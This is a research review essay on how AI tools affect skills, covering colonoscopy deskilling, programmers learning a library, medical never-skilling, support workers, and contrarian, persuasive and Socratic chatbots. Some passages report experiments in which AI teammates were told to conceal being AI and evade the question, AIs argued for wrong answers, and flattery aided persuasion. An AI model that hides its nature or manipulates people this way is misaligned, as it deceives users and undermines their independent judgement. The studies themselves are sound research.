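Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four clinics that began using an AI detection system at the end of 2021. The clinics were also in a randomised trial in which the system automatically switched on for some days and off for others, so the same doctors kept doing some examinations without it. The study compared these unaided examinations with ones from the three months before the clinics introduced the AI. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies,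 and they averaged 28 years of experience.

Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, they found one in 145 of the 648 examinations they did without it (22.4%). The drop of 6 percentage points has a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. A comment in the same journal, quoted in Healthcare in Europe (2025), called this "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling".

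The study had no clinics that went without AI over the same months, so any other change that winter could have lowered the rate. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the free capacity to take patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 diagnostic examinations in the second period, including those with AI, up from 795 in the first. The extra patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, but the researchers could not fully check this because they did not know why 37% of the patients in the main comparison had come for an examination. They also had no record of how long the doctors spent looking for adenomas.

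Chance may have contributed too. The rate fell by 12 points at the clinic where it started highest, at 39.7%, and by less at the two clinics where it started near 22%. As Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge, a rate that is high partly by chance tends to fall on its own.

Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI, which is lower than their unaided rate before they started using it, though the difference could be due to chance. The result is puzzling because AI has raised detection by about 8 points in randomised trials. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that those trials may have exaggerated the benefit because the doctors in them had got worse at working unaided. It's at least as likely that patients in the second period had fewer adenomas, which would lower the detection rates both with and without AI.

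Budzyń and two co-authors, replying to letters about the study, said it was meant to generate hypotheses and called for rigorous trials.

### A trial in Norway

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in the Polish study. A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), looked for the same effect and did not find it. In the trial, 13 doctors performed 5,013 examinations in all, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The outcome was the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across. Yuichi Mori was also an author of the Polish study.

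| Examinations with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six doctors with over 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven doctors with 100 to 1,000 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was reliably better or worse afterwards than at the start.

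Pedersen and colleagues think the two studies differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If so, any deskilling might fade once doctors stop using AI. That is only partly reassuring, because few clinics will give up a tool they have paid for. A doctor whose system fails for a day is in the same position as the Polish doctors.

The Norwegian result also does not rule out some harm. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall of about 5 points. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The less experienced doctors' last phase came an average of 17 months after their first, so they might have been expected to improve with practice, and the AI could have cancelled some of that improvement. Only a comparison group that never used AI could settle this.

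### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised experiment on how programmers learn a new tool in the middle of a job. The 52 participants wrote Python code at least once a week, but none had used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with it. All of them could read instructions and search the web, and half also had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could see their code and would write the whole solution on request. The researchers told everyone to work as fast as they could and afterwards gave them a 14-question quiz without AI.

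The programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, an AI company that supported the research and sells coding assistants. Shen and Tamkin's paper gives a slightly smaller gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The programmers with AI finished only about two minutes faster, a difference that could easily be chance. Some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the AI.

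The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to the programmers without AI having run into more errors. The typical programmer without AI hit three and had to fix them, while the typical programmer with AI hit one. Some of these errors came from the Trio features that the quiz covered.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the programmers with AI by how they had used it.

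| How they used the AI | People | Quiz score | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it check and fix their code repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 |

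The people who asked only about concepts, or for explanations along with code, scored about as well as the programmers without AI. Only the two people in the fourth row did clearly better, and they are too few to mean much. The careful users seem to have avoided harm without gaining anything, much like the Turkish students with the guided tutor. Anthropic notes that the analysis does not show that these habits caused the scores, and better programmers may ask better questions.

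People who kept asking the AI to fix their code scored worst and were the slowest. They also wrote more messages than the people who handed over the whole task, so talking to an assistant a lot doesn't guarantee learning. Typing out the AI's code by hand made no noticeable difference compared with pasting it.

The experiment lasted about an hour, and the quiz came right after the task, so it measured what people learned from a first encounter with a tool. The participants' jobs also didn't depend on knowing Trio. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents, which write and run code with little supervision, to do more harm than a chat window. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) supports them, finding that such agents improve productivity but harm understanding.

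In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did so after explicit warnings. The researchers had to move to a platform that recorded screens. Online studies without such checks may underestimate the harm, because some people in the comparison group may be using AI too.

*Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) asked working developers to compare programming with and without AI. They said that with AI they less often stepped through code to see what it did or talked through problems with colleagues, and more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do. They reported practically no change in how often they solved hard problems by themselves. These impressions of their own work may be wrong, since the students in the Turkish trial misjudged theirs.

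### Trainees who never had the skill

Ke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Nature Medicine* that trainee doctors who have AI from their first day in a hospital risk *never-skilling*. Developments Today reports their fear that heavy dependence on AI early in training could stop students from developing clinical reasoning at all. They distinguish this from *mis-skilling*, in which students adopt the AI's mistakes as their own way of thinking.

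OnlineMedEd's *Deskilling, Never-Skilling, Mis-Skilling* traces these terms to a 2025 framework in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and quotes Ke and colleagues' phrase for the result, "false proficiency". Suppose a student sees a patient with chest pain, and an AI gives her a ranked list of possible causes and the tests to order. She orders them, the diagnosis is right, and her supervisor gives her a good mark. After 200 cases like this, nobody, including the student, knows whether she could have made the list herself.

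Ke and colleagues' article is a Perspective, a journal format for argument, and there is little direct evidence of never-skilling in medicine. The Norwegian trial doesn't provide any, because even its less experienced doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies. Shen and Tamkin's experiment comes closer, but it covers one programming library over one hour, not years of hospital training. The argument is still plausible, because a skill that people build by working through cases will suffer if they stop working through them.

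Ke and colleagues do not want to keep AI out of medical schools. In *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education*, a summary of their article, Monnerat writes that the effect of AI depends on how and when it is introduced. According to Sketchy, a company that sells medical training, Ke and colleagues advise schools to test whether students can catch, explain and correct errors planted in an AI's reasoning.

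### Support workers when the system went down

The best evidence that people can learn from AI at work comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 people, most of them in the Philippines, who answered questions by text chat for a large American software company. The company gradually gave its workers an AI that suggested replies during the chat and linked to technical documents, but the workers decided what to send. Its developers had trained the AI on past conversations, with labels showing which ones came from the best workers.

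Workers who had the AI solved 15% more problems per hour. The least skilled gained the most, and workers with two months' experience and the AI did as well as workers with more than six months' experience without it. The most skilled gained little speed, and the quality of their conversations fell slightly.

The system sometimes broke down for minutes or hours, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at how long chats took during the big outages. Workers who had used the AI for only a month were hardly faster than before they had it, but after three months they were faster even without its suggestions. NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI*, a summary of the research, takes this as a sign that the AI did not deskill workers and that they had learned and retained answers.

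The evidence is weaker than this summary implies. Outages were rare and not random, and the estimated gains were larger during them (15% to 25%) than when the AI was working (10% to 15%). It's hard to see why losing the AI would make people faster, so the chats during outages were probably different in some way. The researchers could measure only how long each chat lasted, not whether the worker solved the problem. They also did not report outage results for new workers separately, so we don't know whether new workers, who gained the most with the AI, also kept the most without it.

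### Why the results might differ

The three jobs require different skills. A support worker improves partly by collecting good answers. If the AI shows her how to fix a payroll error in March, she can use the same fix in April. A doctor looking for adenomas has to keep looking carefully, and because each patient's bowel is new, she can't reuse earlier answers. The programmers took a quiz on why programs like theirs fail, and having a finished program helped them little.

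The suggestions also gave the support workers worked examples, since each was close to what an excellent colleague would have typed. A box around a polyp, by contrast, shows the doctor where to look this time but not how a good searcher moves her eyes. Good examples are not enough by themselves, though. The programmers who had the AI write everything received correct code and learned little from it.

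What people do with the advice may matter most. In *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, Tsipursky (2026) proposes that workers get useful feedback when they edit a suggestion, see how the customer reacts and then handle the next case, whereas students who copy a solution skip the practice. Tsipursky presents this as an untested hypothesis, but some of the customer support data fit it. Workers followed only 38% of suggestions on average, and the system offered none in 30% to 40% of chats even when it was running normally, so they still practised on their own every day.

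The support workers who at first followed the AI's suggestions most closely kept their gains during outages, while those who often ignored them kept none. But the programmers who relied most on the AI, whether to write their code or to fix it, learned least. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that workers who never try the AI's advice never find out that customers like it. Following advice may therefore help people learn when it leads them to try something new, but hinder them when the AI does the work for them. This remains a guess, because no study has randomly assigned people to these different ways of using the same AI at work.

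### Which skills can people afford to lose?

Losing a skill is not always bad. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter replying to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call the process *skill reallocation*. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and put their attention elsewhere. A doctor who no longer has to scan every frame for polyps can take more care to expose the whole lining of the bowel and to judge which growths matter. Van de Sande and colleagues compare this with calculators and autopilot. The physician who writes as samirgrovermd, in *Neverskilling*, thinks never-skilling is certain to happen and that the interesting question is which skills people will never learn.

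If an AI is reliable, always available and better than its user, the user may lose little by letting her own skill decline. Keeping a skill takes time that a doctor could spend on something else, and a human check is not always worth having. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of more than 100 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the AI alone or the best people alone.

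The trade gets worse when one of those conditions fails. A detection system can only mark what the camera shows. In another letter about the Polish study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov point out that current systems do not warn doctors when they have left part of the lining unexposed. They also cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors using AI moved their eyes over less of the image, as if waiting for the AI to mark something. This suggests the doctors were not using the attention they had saved to search more thoroughly.

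Losing a skill by relying on AI is worst when a person's job is to check the AI, because checking requires that skill. The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study lost most on finding errors, which is what someone supervising AI-written code has to do. Checking is also hard work. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), AI help increased the mental effort of understanding code for both experienced and inexperienced programmers, because they had to follow the code and compare it with the AI's description of it. Tsipursky describes an experiment with 758 consultants in which those with AI did better on most tasks but were less likely to solve a problem chosen to be beyond the AI's abilities, where its answer was convincing but wrong and they needed their own judgement.

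The history of calculators offers only limited reassurance about AI. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how people in the 1960s feared calculators would ruin children's mathematics, and how schools prevented this by adapting to protect the core skills. Children still learn to add before they get a calculator, so a child who presses the wrong key may notice that 19 times 21 cannot be 40. AI is also used for judgement and interpretation, where a wrong answer is harder to spot.

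Van de Sande and colleagues accept that reallocation becomes unsafe when institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need if the AI is unavailable or misleading. They want hospitals to track doctors' performance with and without AI separately and to schedule regular practice with the AI switched off. Such practice could harm patients if a doctor misses a polyp that the AI would have caught. Doing some of it on simulators, which they also suggest, would avoid that risk.

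## Chatbots that argue the opposite side

The AI in the clinics and support centres made a job easier, whereas a chatbot that argues the opposite side is meant to make its user work harder. It defends the view she rejects and leaves her to answer. In Iordanou and Kuhn's experiment, children who faced human opponents used evidence better than children who talked only to allies. Researchers have begun to test whether a chatbot can replace the human opponent.

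In *More Correcting or Confounding?*, Brender, Perez and colleagues (2026) built ArguBot, a chatbot that always disagreed with its user, for a graduate robotics course with 172 students. If a student's claim was wrong, ArguBot countered it with arguments from the lecture materials, which a search program supplied during the conversation. If the claim was right, ArguBot countered it with a common student misconception.

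Suppose a student says, correctly, that a robot that tracks its position only by counting wheel turns will gradually lose its place. ArguBot might reply that a precise enough counter would prevent this, and the student has to explain why small wheel slips would still add up. If she had guessed or memorised the answer, she now finds out that she can't defend it. The danger is that she is persuaded by the misconception and gives up her correct answer. The researchers therefore looked at both how often students corrected wrong answers and how often they kept right ones.

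Over a semester, students could argue with classmates during lessons and with ArguBot after class. The analysis covers 85 students who took part in class and 68 who used the bot, and some may have done both. Neither outcome differed reliably between the two kinds of partner. In a survey of 57 students after the semester, ArguBot got lower ratings than a human partner, including for interest and enjoyment.

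The groups were small enough to hide a sizeable difference in either direction, so the result doesn't establish that the chatbot was as good as a classmate. Students chose whether to take part, and those who log on after class to argue with a chatbot are probably keener than average, which could make the bot look better than it is. Because the trial compared two kinds of argument, it can't show whether either worked better than thinking the question over alone. The test questions were about robotics, so we don't know whether anyone got better at arguing.

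The lower enjoyment matters because few students will choose to practise for years with a partner they like less than a classmate. Kuhn and Crowell's students practised for that long, but in lessons they had to attend.

### A contrarian teammate in disguise

People may react badly to an AI opponent because they know it is an AI. Yan, Jin and colleagues (2025) hid this from participants in *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates*. They put 212 adults into 92 online groups of three, and in 64 of the groups the third member was GPT-5 under a human name. Half of these AI teammates praised ideas and looked for agreement, while the other half questioned suggestions, interrupted any consensus and were sometimes curt. Both types had instructions to write casually, make spelling mistakes and dodge the question if anyone asked whether they were AI. Afterwards, people identified the AI correctly only about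 28% of the time.

The groups imagined that their plane had crashed in frozen woods. Each person ranked twelve salvaged items alone by their value for survival, discussed them with the group for ten minutes, and then ranked them alone again. The error score adds up how far each item is from its place in an expert ranking, so putting the compass fifth when the experts put it eleventh adds 6 points. The average error before the discussion was 46.

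| Group | Average error, alone, after the discussion |
|---|---|
| Three humans | 43.2 |
| Two humans and a supportive AI | 37.3 |
| Two humans and a contrarian AI | 32.5 |

Yan and colleagues estimated that a contrarian AI reduced the error by about 10 points compared with an all-human group, after adjusting for people's first rankings and how they took part in the discussion. The supportive AI reduced it by about 4 points, which could be due to chance.

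This is the best result for disagreement by an AI, but people were repeating the task they had just discussed, so it doesn't show transfer. The exercise is also a well-known one from a 1987 textbook, and the expert ranking may have been in GPT-5's training data. If so, some of the gain could have come from good answers the AI gave during the conversation, and a contrarian AI that insisted on its own view would pass on more of them. The AI was not simply reciting the ranking, though, because in one message that the researchers quote, the contrarian dismisses the cigarette lighter for having no fluid, while the experts rank it first because its spark can start a fire. Testing people on a different survival problem would have shown whether they had learned to reason better or had only learned better answers to this one.

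A school could not disguise AI teammates without lying to its students. Yan and colleagues call for a comparison of hidden and disclosed AI teammates.

### How much contradiction students accept

Most chatbots give way when a user pushes back, which ends the argument. In *Exploring Learners' Expectations and Engagement When Collaborating with Constructively Controversial Peer Agents*, Tanprasert, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how students respond to a chatbot that holds firm. Their design follows *constructive controversy*, a teaching method in which partners with opposing views work towards a shared goal and criticise each other's ideas but not each other.

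Each of 144 undergraduates used two chatbots, one after the other, to prepare arguments for a debate on questions such as whether good intentions excuse bad outcomes. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4 and disagreed with the student's position. One had only general instructions and could stop pushing back altogether if a student kept asking it for the next argument. The stricter one had a second program that checked every turn for too little or too much conflict and told the chatbot to push back or look for common ground. This chatbot sometimes insisted on finishing the current argument before starting another.

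The stricter chatbot made conversations longer, but students did not write better arguments. Students marked more of its messages as too contradictory, and more of the easygoing chatbot's messages as too cooperative.

Tanprasert and colleagues sorted the students into 77 who valued efficiency and control and 67 who valued being challenged. With the stricter chatbot, the students who wanted efficiency felt less in control, were less motivated, and wrote a narrower range of arguments. Of the 67 who wanted a challenge, 56 preferred the stricter chatbot. One of them would rather work with someone "absolutely stubborn rather than someone who agreed with everything I had to say". The sorting relied partly on students' comments about the two chatbots, so some of the difference between the groups follows from how the researchers defined them.

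People who choose a chatbot that argues with them may be those who already like arguments. Those who most need practice answering objections may switch to a more agreeable assistant. Teachers can require students to use the chatbot that argues, but adults at home will use whichever one they like.

The students wrote their arguments with the chatbot open. None worked alone for comparison or took a test afterwards, so the results show only how they performed with help. *Learning to give a complete argument with a conversational agent* reports an experiment that did look at what people wrote alone, after practising with an agent that coached them in giving complete arguments. They wrote a higher percentage of argumentative sentences than a comparison group, both on the same subject and on a new one. But the differences reach the usual threshold for significance only on a one-sided test, which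 leaves out the possibility that practice made people worse. The percentage of argumentative sentences is also a poor measure of how good the arguments were.

### Arguing about politics with a chatbot

Adults who disagree about politics often avoid the subject, so a chatbot may be the only opponent some of them will talk to. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) recruited 527 Americans. Of these, 469 argued with a chatbot and 58 wrote an essay without one, on topics that included postal voting and oil drilling. The researchers randomly assigned some people to argue for the view they already held and others to argue against it. Two weeks later, everyone who returned did the same exercise on a new topic.

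The chatbot argued against whichever side the participant had to defend. For example, if a woman who supports postal voting had to argue for it, the chatbot argued against it. If she had to argue against it, the chatbot defended her real opinion.

| | Argued for their own view | Argued against their own view |
|---|---|---|
| What the chatbot defended | the opposing view | the participant's own view |
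| Gap between feelings about people who agree and people who disagree, straight afterwards | shrank more | shrank less |
| Understanding of the other side, compared with people who wrote an essay | higher | lower |
| General habit of taking other people's perspective, between the sessions | no further change | small rise |

Based on classroom research, Zhu and colleagues expected arguing against one's own view to do more good. In the short run it did less, by about 0.2 standard deviations on the first measure. The table suggests that this was because the chatbot gave people reasons for what they already believed while they were trying to think through the other side, whereas people who wrote an essay against their own view only had to think through the other side.

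The delayed rise in perspective-taking suggests the opposite, and it fits the idea that arguments people have to produce themselves persuade them more lastingly. But the rise was small (0.17 standard deviations), the researchers had not planned the analysis beforehand, and the comparison group of essay writers had only ten people. Neither group of chatbot users was reliably better at perspective-taking after the two sessions than before them.

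People who argued against their own view felt warmer towards the other side afterwards when the researchers framed the exchange as a discussion rather than a debate. The framing made no reliable difference for people defending their own view. Compared with essay writers, people who argued their own side against the chatbot lowered their support for democratic norms. Overall, the chatbot groups did not improve more than the essay groups.

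*LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025) describes ArgumentBot, a chatbot that joined groups of four or five strangers for ten-minute discussions about using AI in healthcare. The researchers had surveyed 66 experts and compiled their arguments into a list. After two, five and eight minutes, ArgumentBot compared the discussion with the list, picked an argument nobody had made, and asked whether the group had considered it.

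Two randomised experiments, with 1,786 and 2,611 people, compared groups with and without a chatbot. In the first, groups with the bot mentioned an average of 16.2 different arguments, about 10% more than the 14.7 in groups without it. In the second, the effect was clearest when the bot appeared as a moderator, with 17.4 arguments compared with 15.4.

The count includes arguments that people mentioned in reply to the bot. The bot put three new arguments into each discussion, and the groups in the first experiment gained only one and a half, so the whole increase could come from people responding to the bot's arguments. That is still useful to a group that has to make a decision. But Vuk and colleagues did not test whether the members would think of more objections the next time, without the bot.

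People also liked the discussions a little less. In most versions of the second experiment, people with the bot rated the discussion as less representative of different views, although it contained more of them. They also felt they had less opportunity to take part, though they posted as evenly as people in the other groups.

### Changing a mind and improving one

Much of this research on adults measures whether people's opinions or feelings changed. That is reasonable if the goal is to reduce hostility between political camps, but it is a poor measure of reasoning.

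An opinion scale doesn't measure whether arguing with a chatbot improved someone's reasoning. Suppose Dana opposes postal voting, argues with a chatbot for fifteen minutes and ends up in favour. She may have found a flaw in her own case, or she may have given in to six statistics that she couldn't check. The scale would record the same change either way. Her brother might have the same conversation and still oppose postal voting, but be able to explain the best argument for it and why he finds it unconvincing. The scale would record no effect, although he has gained the skill that Kuhn spent three years trying to teach.

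In subjects with known answers, changing someone's mind can improve their understanding. In *From Intuition to Understanding (2025)*, physics students who had answered a question incorrectly each talked with an AI that had the correct answer and a summary of their explanation. Its instructions were to "very effectively persuade" the student to correct the misconception and to end each message with a question about any remaining doubts. A student is better off without a false belief about force. But she might have dropped it because the AI was fluent and sounded sure, in which case the same method would work just as well to teach her a false belief.

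There is evidence for this worry. *Can AI Teach Dialogue Skills to College Students?* (Carlson, 2026), a review for the non-profit Constructive Dialogue Institute, cites an experiment in which three rounds of conversation with an AI cut people's belief in a conspiracy theory by 20% on average, and the effect lasted two months. The review also cites later work in which AI convinced people to believe conspiracy theories.

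AI is now very good at arguing the opposite side. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the main one, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted about something unrelated to politics.

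| Human persuaders | Points they moved opinion | Further points AI moved it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They helped choose the topics, had paid time to research them, and earned bonuses for results. The coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. It led them to include more facts in their messages, but their small improvement could be due to chance. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending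 on the group. In a separate experiment, AI raised more than three times as much money for a charity as professional canvassers.

The AI's lead over the coached debaters seems to come from the volume of text it produced. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead disappeared.

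Long, dense arguments make a chatbot a poor practice partner. A twelve-year-old in Kuhn and Crowell's programme got one objection at a time and several minutes with a teammate to work out a reply. Someone facing a dense 300-word argument can accept or ignore it but can hardly answer all of it, so she gets little practice at arguing. The AI in these experiments was told to persuade, and a teacher would give it different instructions. But any chatbot that argues a side well has to give reasons for it, which is also how the AI in the experiments tried to persuade people.

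### Good arguments for wrong answers

ArguBot's design depends on students noticing when its case is bad. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that they will. In the experiments, people answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them, for up to five minutes each, with an AI that argued for one of the answers. In the first four conversations, the AI always argued for the right answer with some people and always for the wrong answer with others. The researchers then looked at how often it persuaded people in the fifth.

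When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, they learned which AIs to trust. An AI that had been right persuaded them 67% of the time, while one that had been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, four conversations of bad reasoning did not make people warier. The AI that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that had always been right.

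The questions were deliberately tricky, and people in a trial run got 47% of them right, slightly worse than tossing a coin. In two of the four experiments, the fifth question was also the one each person felt least sure about, so they lost little by giving way. People who know a subject well would probably resist more. But an arguing partner would be opposing students, who by definition don't know the subject well.

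Jones and colleagues expected true claims to be easier to argue for, but they found only limited evidence of this, mostly when people were already confident in their answer. People who scored high on a questionnaire about enjoying hard thinking were best at resisting persuasion. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion, and general assistants tend to flatter users without being asked. A chatbot that opens each rebuttal by praising the user's insight may therefore be harder to resist than a blunt one.

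*Sense and Sensibility (2025)* reports similar behaviour among high-school students who answered questions, heard a robot argue for an answer, and then answered again. Students switched to the robot's answer 139 times, and only 13 students ever resisted it. Twenty-five students gave in on at least one question where the robot was deceiving them, even though those were the easy questions.

### Safeguards

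There is little evidence that the most obvious safeguard, telling people they are arguing with an AI, helps. Labeling ArgumentBot as an AI did not reliably change how many arguments people made with it. Jones and colleagues found that people followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time, so the label may even increase trust.

A more useful notice would tell students how the chatbot behaves, including that it will oppose them even when they are right. Tanprasert and colleagues came closest to testing this by describing each chatbot's design to half of their students beforehand. Of the students who were told, those who valued efficiency found the stricter chatbot more rational, but they wrote weaker arguments than students who had not been told, mainly because they left out replies to the opposing side. Students who know that disagreement is part of the exercise may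 feel less need to answer it.

There is much better evidence for showing people the right answer afterwards, which more than halved the influence of an always-wrong AI in Jones and colleagues' experiments. This is easy in a robotics course but impossible for questions about voting or euthanasia, which are the ones people most want to practice arguing about.

Designers could also make the chatbot's replies shorter and slower. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the length and speed of a chatbot's replies, its persuasive effect fell by about 4 points, but it was still as persuasive as a champion debater with eight hours of coaching and about twice as persuasive as an ordinary person. Short replies are also easier for a learner to answer, an advantage the experiment did not measure.

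The chatbot could also argue both sides in turn, so that it doesn't persuade people in only one direction. None of these experiments tested this directly. Zhu and colleagues gave each person one side throughout, and their results suggest that each side has different benefits. Hearing the opposing case helped people understand it immediately, while having to make that case may have helped later. A person who first defended her own view and then swapped would get both benefits. The two cases would need to be equally strong, though. Carlson warns that AI simulations of political opponents can be caricatures, because they draw on media and online arguments that tend towards the extreme. Someone who practises against a caricature may come away with a worse idea of what the other side thinks.

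A chatbot that announced who had won would certainly undermine the user's independent judgement, but leaving the verdict to her protects it only if she can first check what the chatbot told her. In Hackenburg's and Jones's experiments, the AI changed many of the final ratings and answers, even though participants entered these themselves.

Carlson would avoid most of these problems by having colleges start with AI coaches that give feedback on a student's technique. He rates conversation partners as the riskiest use of AI for teaching dialogue and finds no clear evidence that they build skills that carry over. He cites a study of negotiation training in which people improved only when they received targeted feedback between rounds against an AI. His institute makes educational materials, so it has some interest in steering colleges towards purpose-built tools. His advice about feedback is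 still sound, and the middle-school programme also set aside time for review. When classmates are willing, Carlson prefers human dialogue with a good facilitator, and ArguBot's results give a school no reason to disagree. The case for an AI opponent is strongest for people who have nobody to argue with.

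## A chatbot that questions a student's essay and writes none of it

A Socratic chatbot asks a student what she means, how she knows and what would follow if she were right, and she has to come up with the answers. Unlike a chatbot that argues the opposite side, it makes no case that she might simply accept.

*Thinking Is Not Writing* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) describes MAIKE, a chatbot that reads a student's draft of an argumentative essay, looks for weak points and asks about them one at a time. Its instructions forbid it to suggest arguments or write any of the essay.

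### How MAIKE settles on a question

MAIKE splits the work into many separate requests to a language model. In one, the model labels the parts of the essay: the stance (the writer's main position), claims that support the stance, premises that support the claims, and rebuttals that bring in opposing views. The model marks each part as strong or weak, notes any kind of part that is missing, and picks the two weakest. In three more requests, it rates the whole essay on how sound its reasoning is, how persuasively it is written, and how fairly it treats other positions.

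Four more requests turn this diagnosis into eight questions. One produces questions about weak passages and must quote them. The other three each produce questions about one of the whole-essay ratings. A separate request then picks one of the eight, based mainly on whether it addresses a real weakness and whether the student can answer it without research. The student sees only that question, not the labels or ratings behind it.

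The conversation starts in *Think* mode, where MAIKE questions the student about the problem it picked. After each message, it updates its notes on what she seems to understand and whether she needs support, a clearer explanation of the question, or a nudge back to the task. It then drafts three replies and sends one. She can press a button to get the question in simpler words, but MAIKE won't answer it.

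When she is ready, or after five messages, the conversation moves to *Write* mode, where MAIKE helps her plan a change to the essay and she decides on the wording. MAIKE then takes up another question. Whenever she submits a new draft, MAIKE compares it with the old one, takes their discussion into account, and starts the diagnosis again.

Write mode exists because students often don't act on feedback. Favero and colleagues cite records from more than 14,000 students, about half of whom made no changes after an AI commented on their writing.

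### A constructed example

Favero and colleagues illustrate the process with an invented example, not a conversation from their study. In it, a student writes that AI makes learning easier because it gives answers quickly, and that getting the right answer means we have learned. MAIKE asks, "How does getting the right answer show that you have learned?"

The student replies that it may only show she copied the answer. MAIKE points out that she has distinguished copying from learning, and asks what would show that she had done more than copy. The student says she could explain why the answer works and solve a similar problem without AI. In Write mode, MAIKE asks how she will change her claim to reflect this. She decides to keep the point about speed and replace the other sentence. Her new version says that a right answer alone doesn't show learning, and adds the two checks.

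Every idea in the revision is the student's, as the design intends, but MAIKE found the weak sentence for her. The example gives her no practice at noticing weak sentences herself, which people need to do when they judge an argument alone. She also has a good reply every time, whereas many real students would type "I don't know".

### Two restrained tutors in Swiss classrooms

In June and July 2026, Favero and colleagues tested MAIKE with 65 students, most of them about 17, at four Swiss secondary schools. The students were taking Theory of Knowledge, an International Baccalaureate course that asks how people know things. They wrote essays on whether using AI changes what it means to learn, in English, a second language for nearly all of them. They drafted alone for about half an hour, then revised for about an hour with a chatbot and no other sources.

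The researchers randomly assigned 31 students to MAIKE and 34 to a plainer tutor. Both used the same language model, screen, buttons and two modes. The plainer tutor worked from a single set of instructions and lacked MAIKE's diagnosis, stock of questions and review of new drafts. It was also instructed not to supply answers or write any of the essay. The analysis excludes three students who mostly went off topic, tried to hack the chatbot or asked it to write the essay.

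| | MAIKE | Plainer tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Students analysed | 30 | 32 |
| Essay score rose | 12 (40%) | 13 (41%) |
| Essay score fell | 0 | 3 (9%) |
| Score for sound reasoning rose | 5 (17%) | 11 (34%) |
| Messages about the ideas in the essay | 56% | 44% |
| Messages about wording, layout or getting feedback | 32% | 44% |

MAIKE's more elaborate design made no visible difference to how many essays improved, but with about 30 students in each group, the true gap could be more than 20 percentage points in either direction. Among students who improved, those using the plainer tutor did so on an average of 2.1 of the three measures, compared with 1.3 for those using MAIKE. Favero and colleagues report how many scores rose, not the average gain, so we can't compare the result with the effect sizes in the English and Turkish trials.

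Favero and colleagues suggest that MAIKE's questions may have kept students from making their essays worse. The evidence for this is thin, because only three essays got worse, all in the plainer tutor's group. If three declines fell at random among the 62 students, all three would land in that group about one time in eight.

The scores are also rough. Two teachers marked the essays without knowing which chatbot each student had used or which draft came first. The researchers started with five measures but dropped two, the use of evidence and the fair treatment of other positions, because the teachers agreed on them no more often than chance would produce. On the remaining three, sound reasoning, persuasiveness and rebuttal, the teachers' agreement ranged from fair to good.

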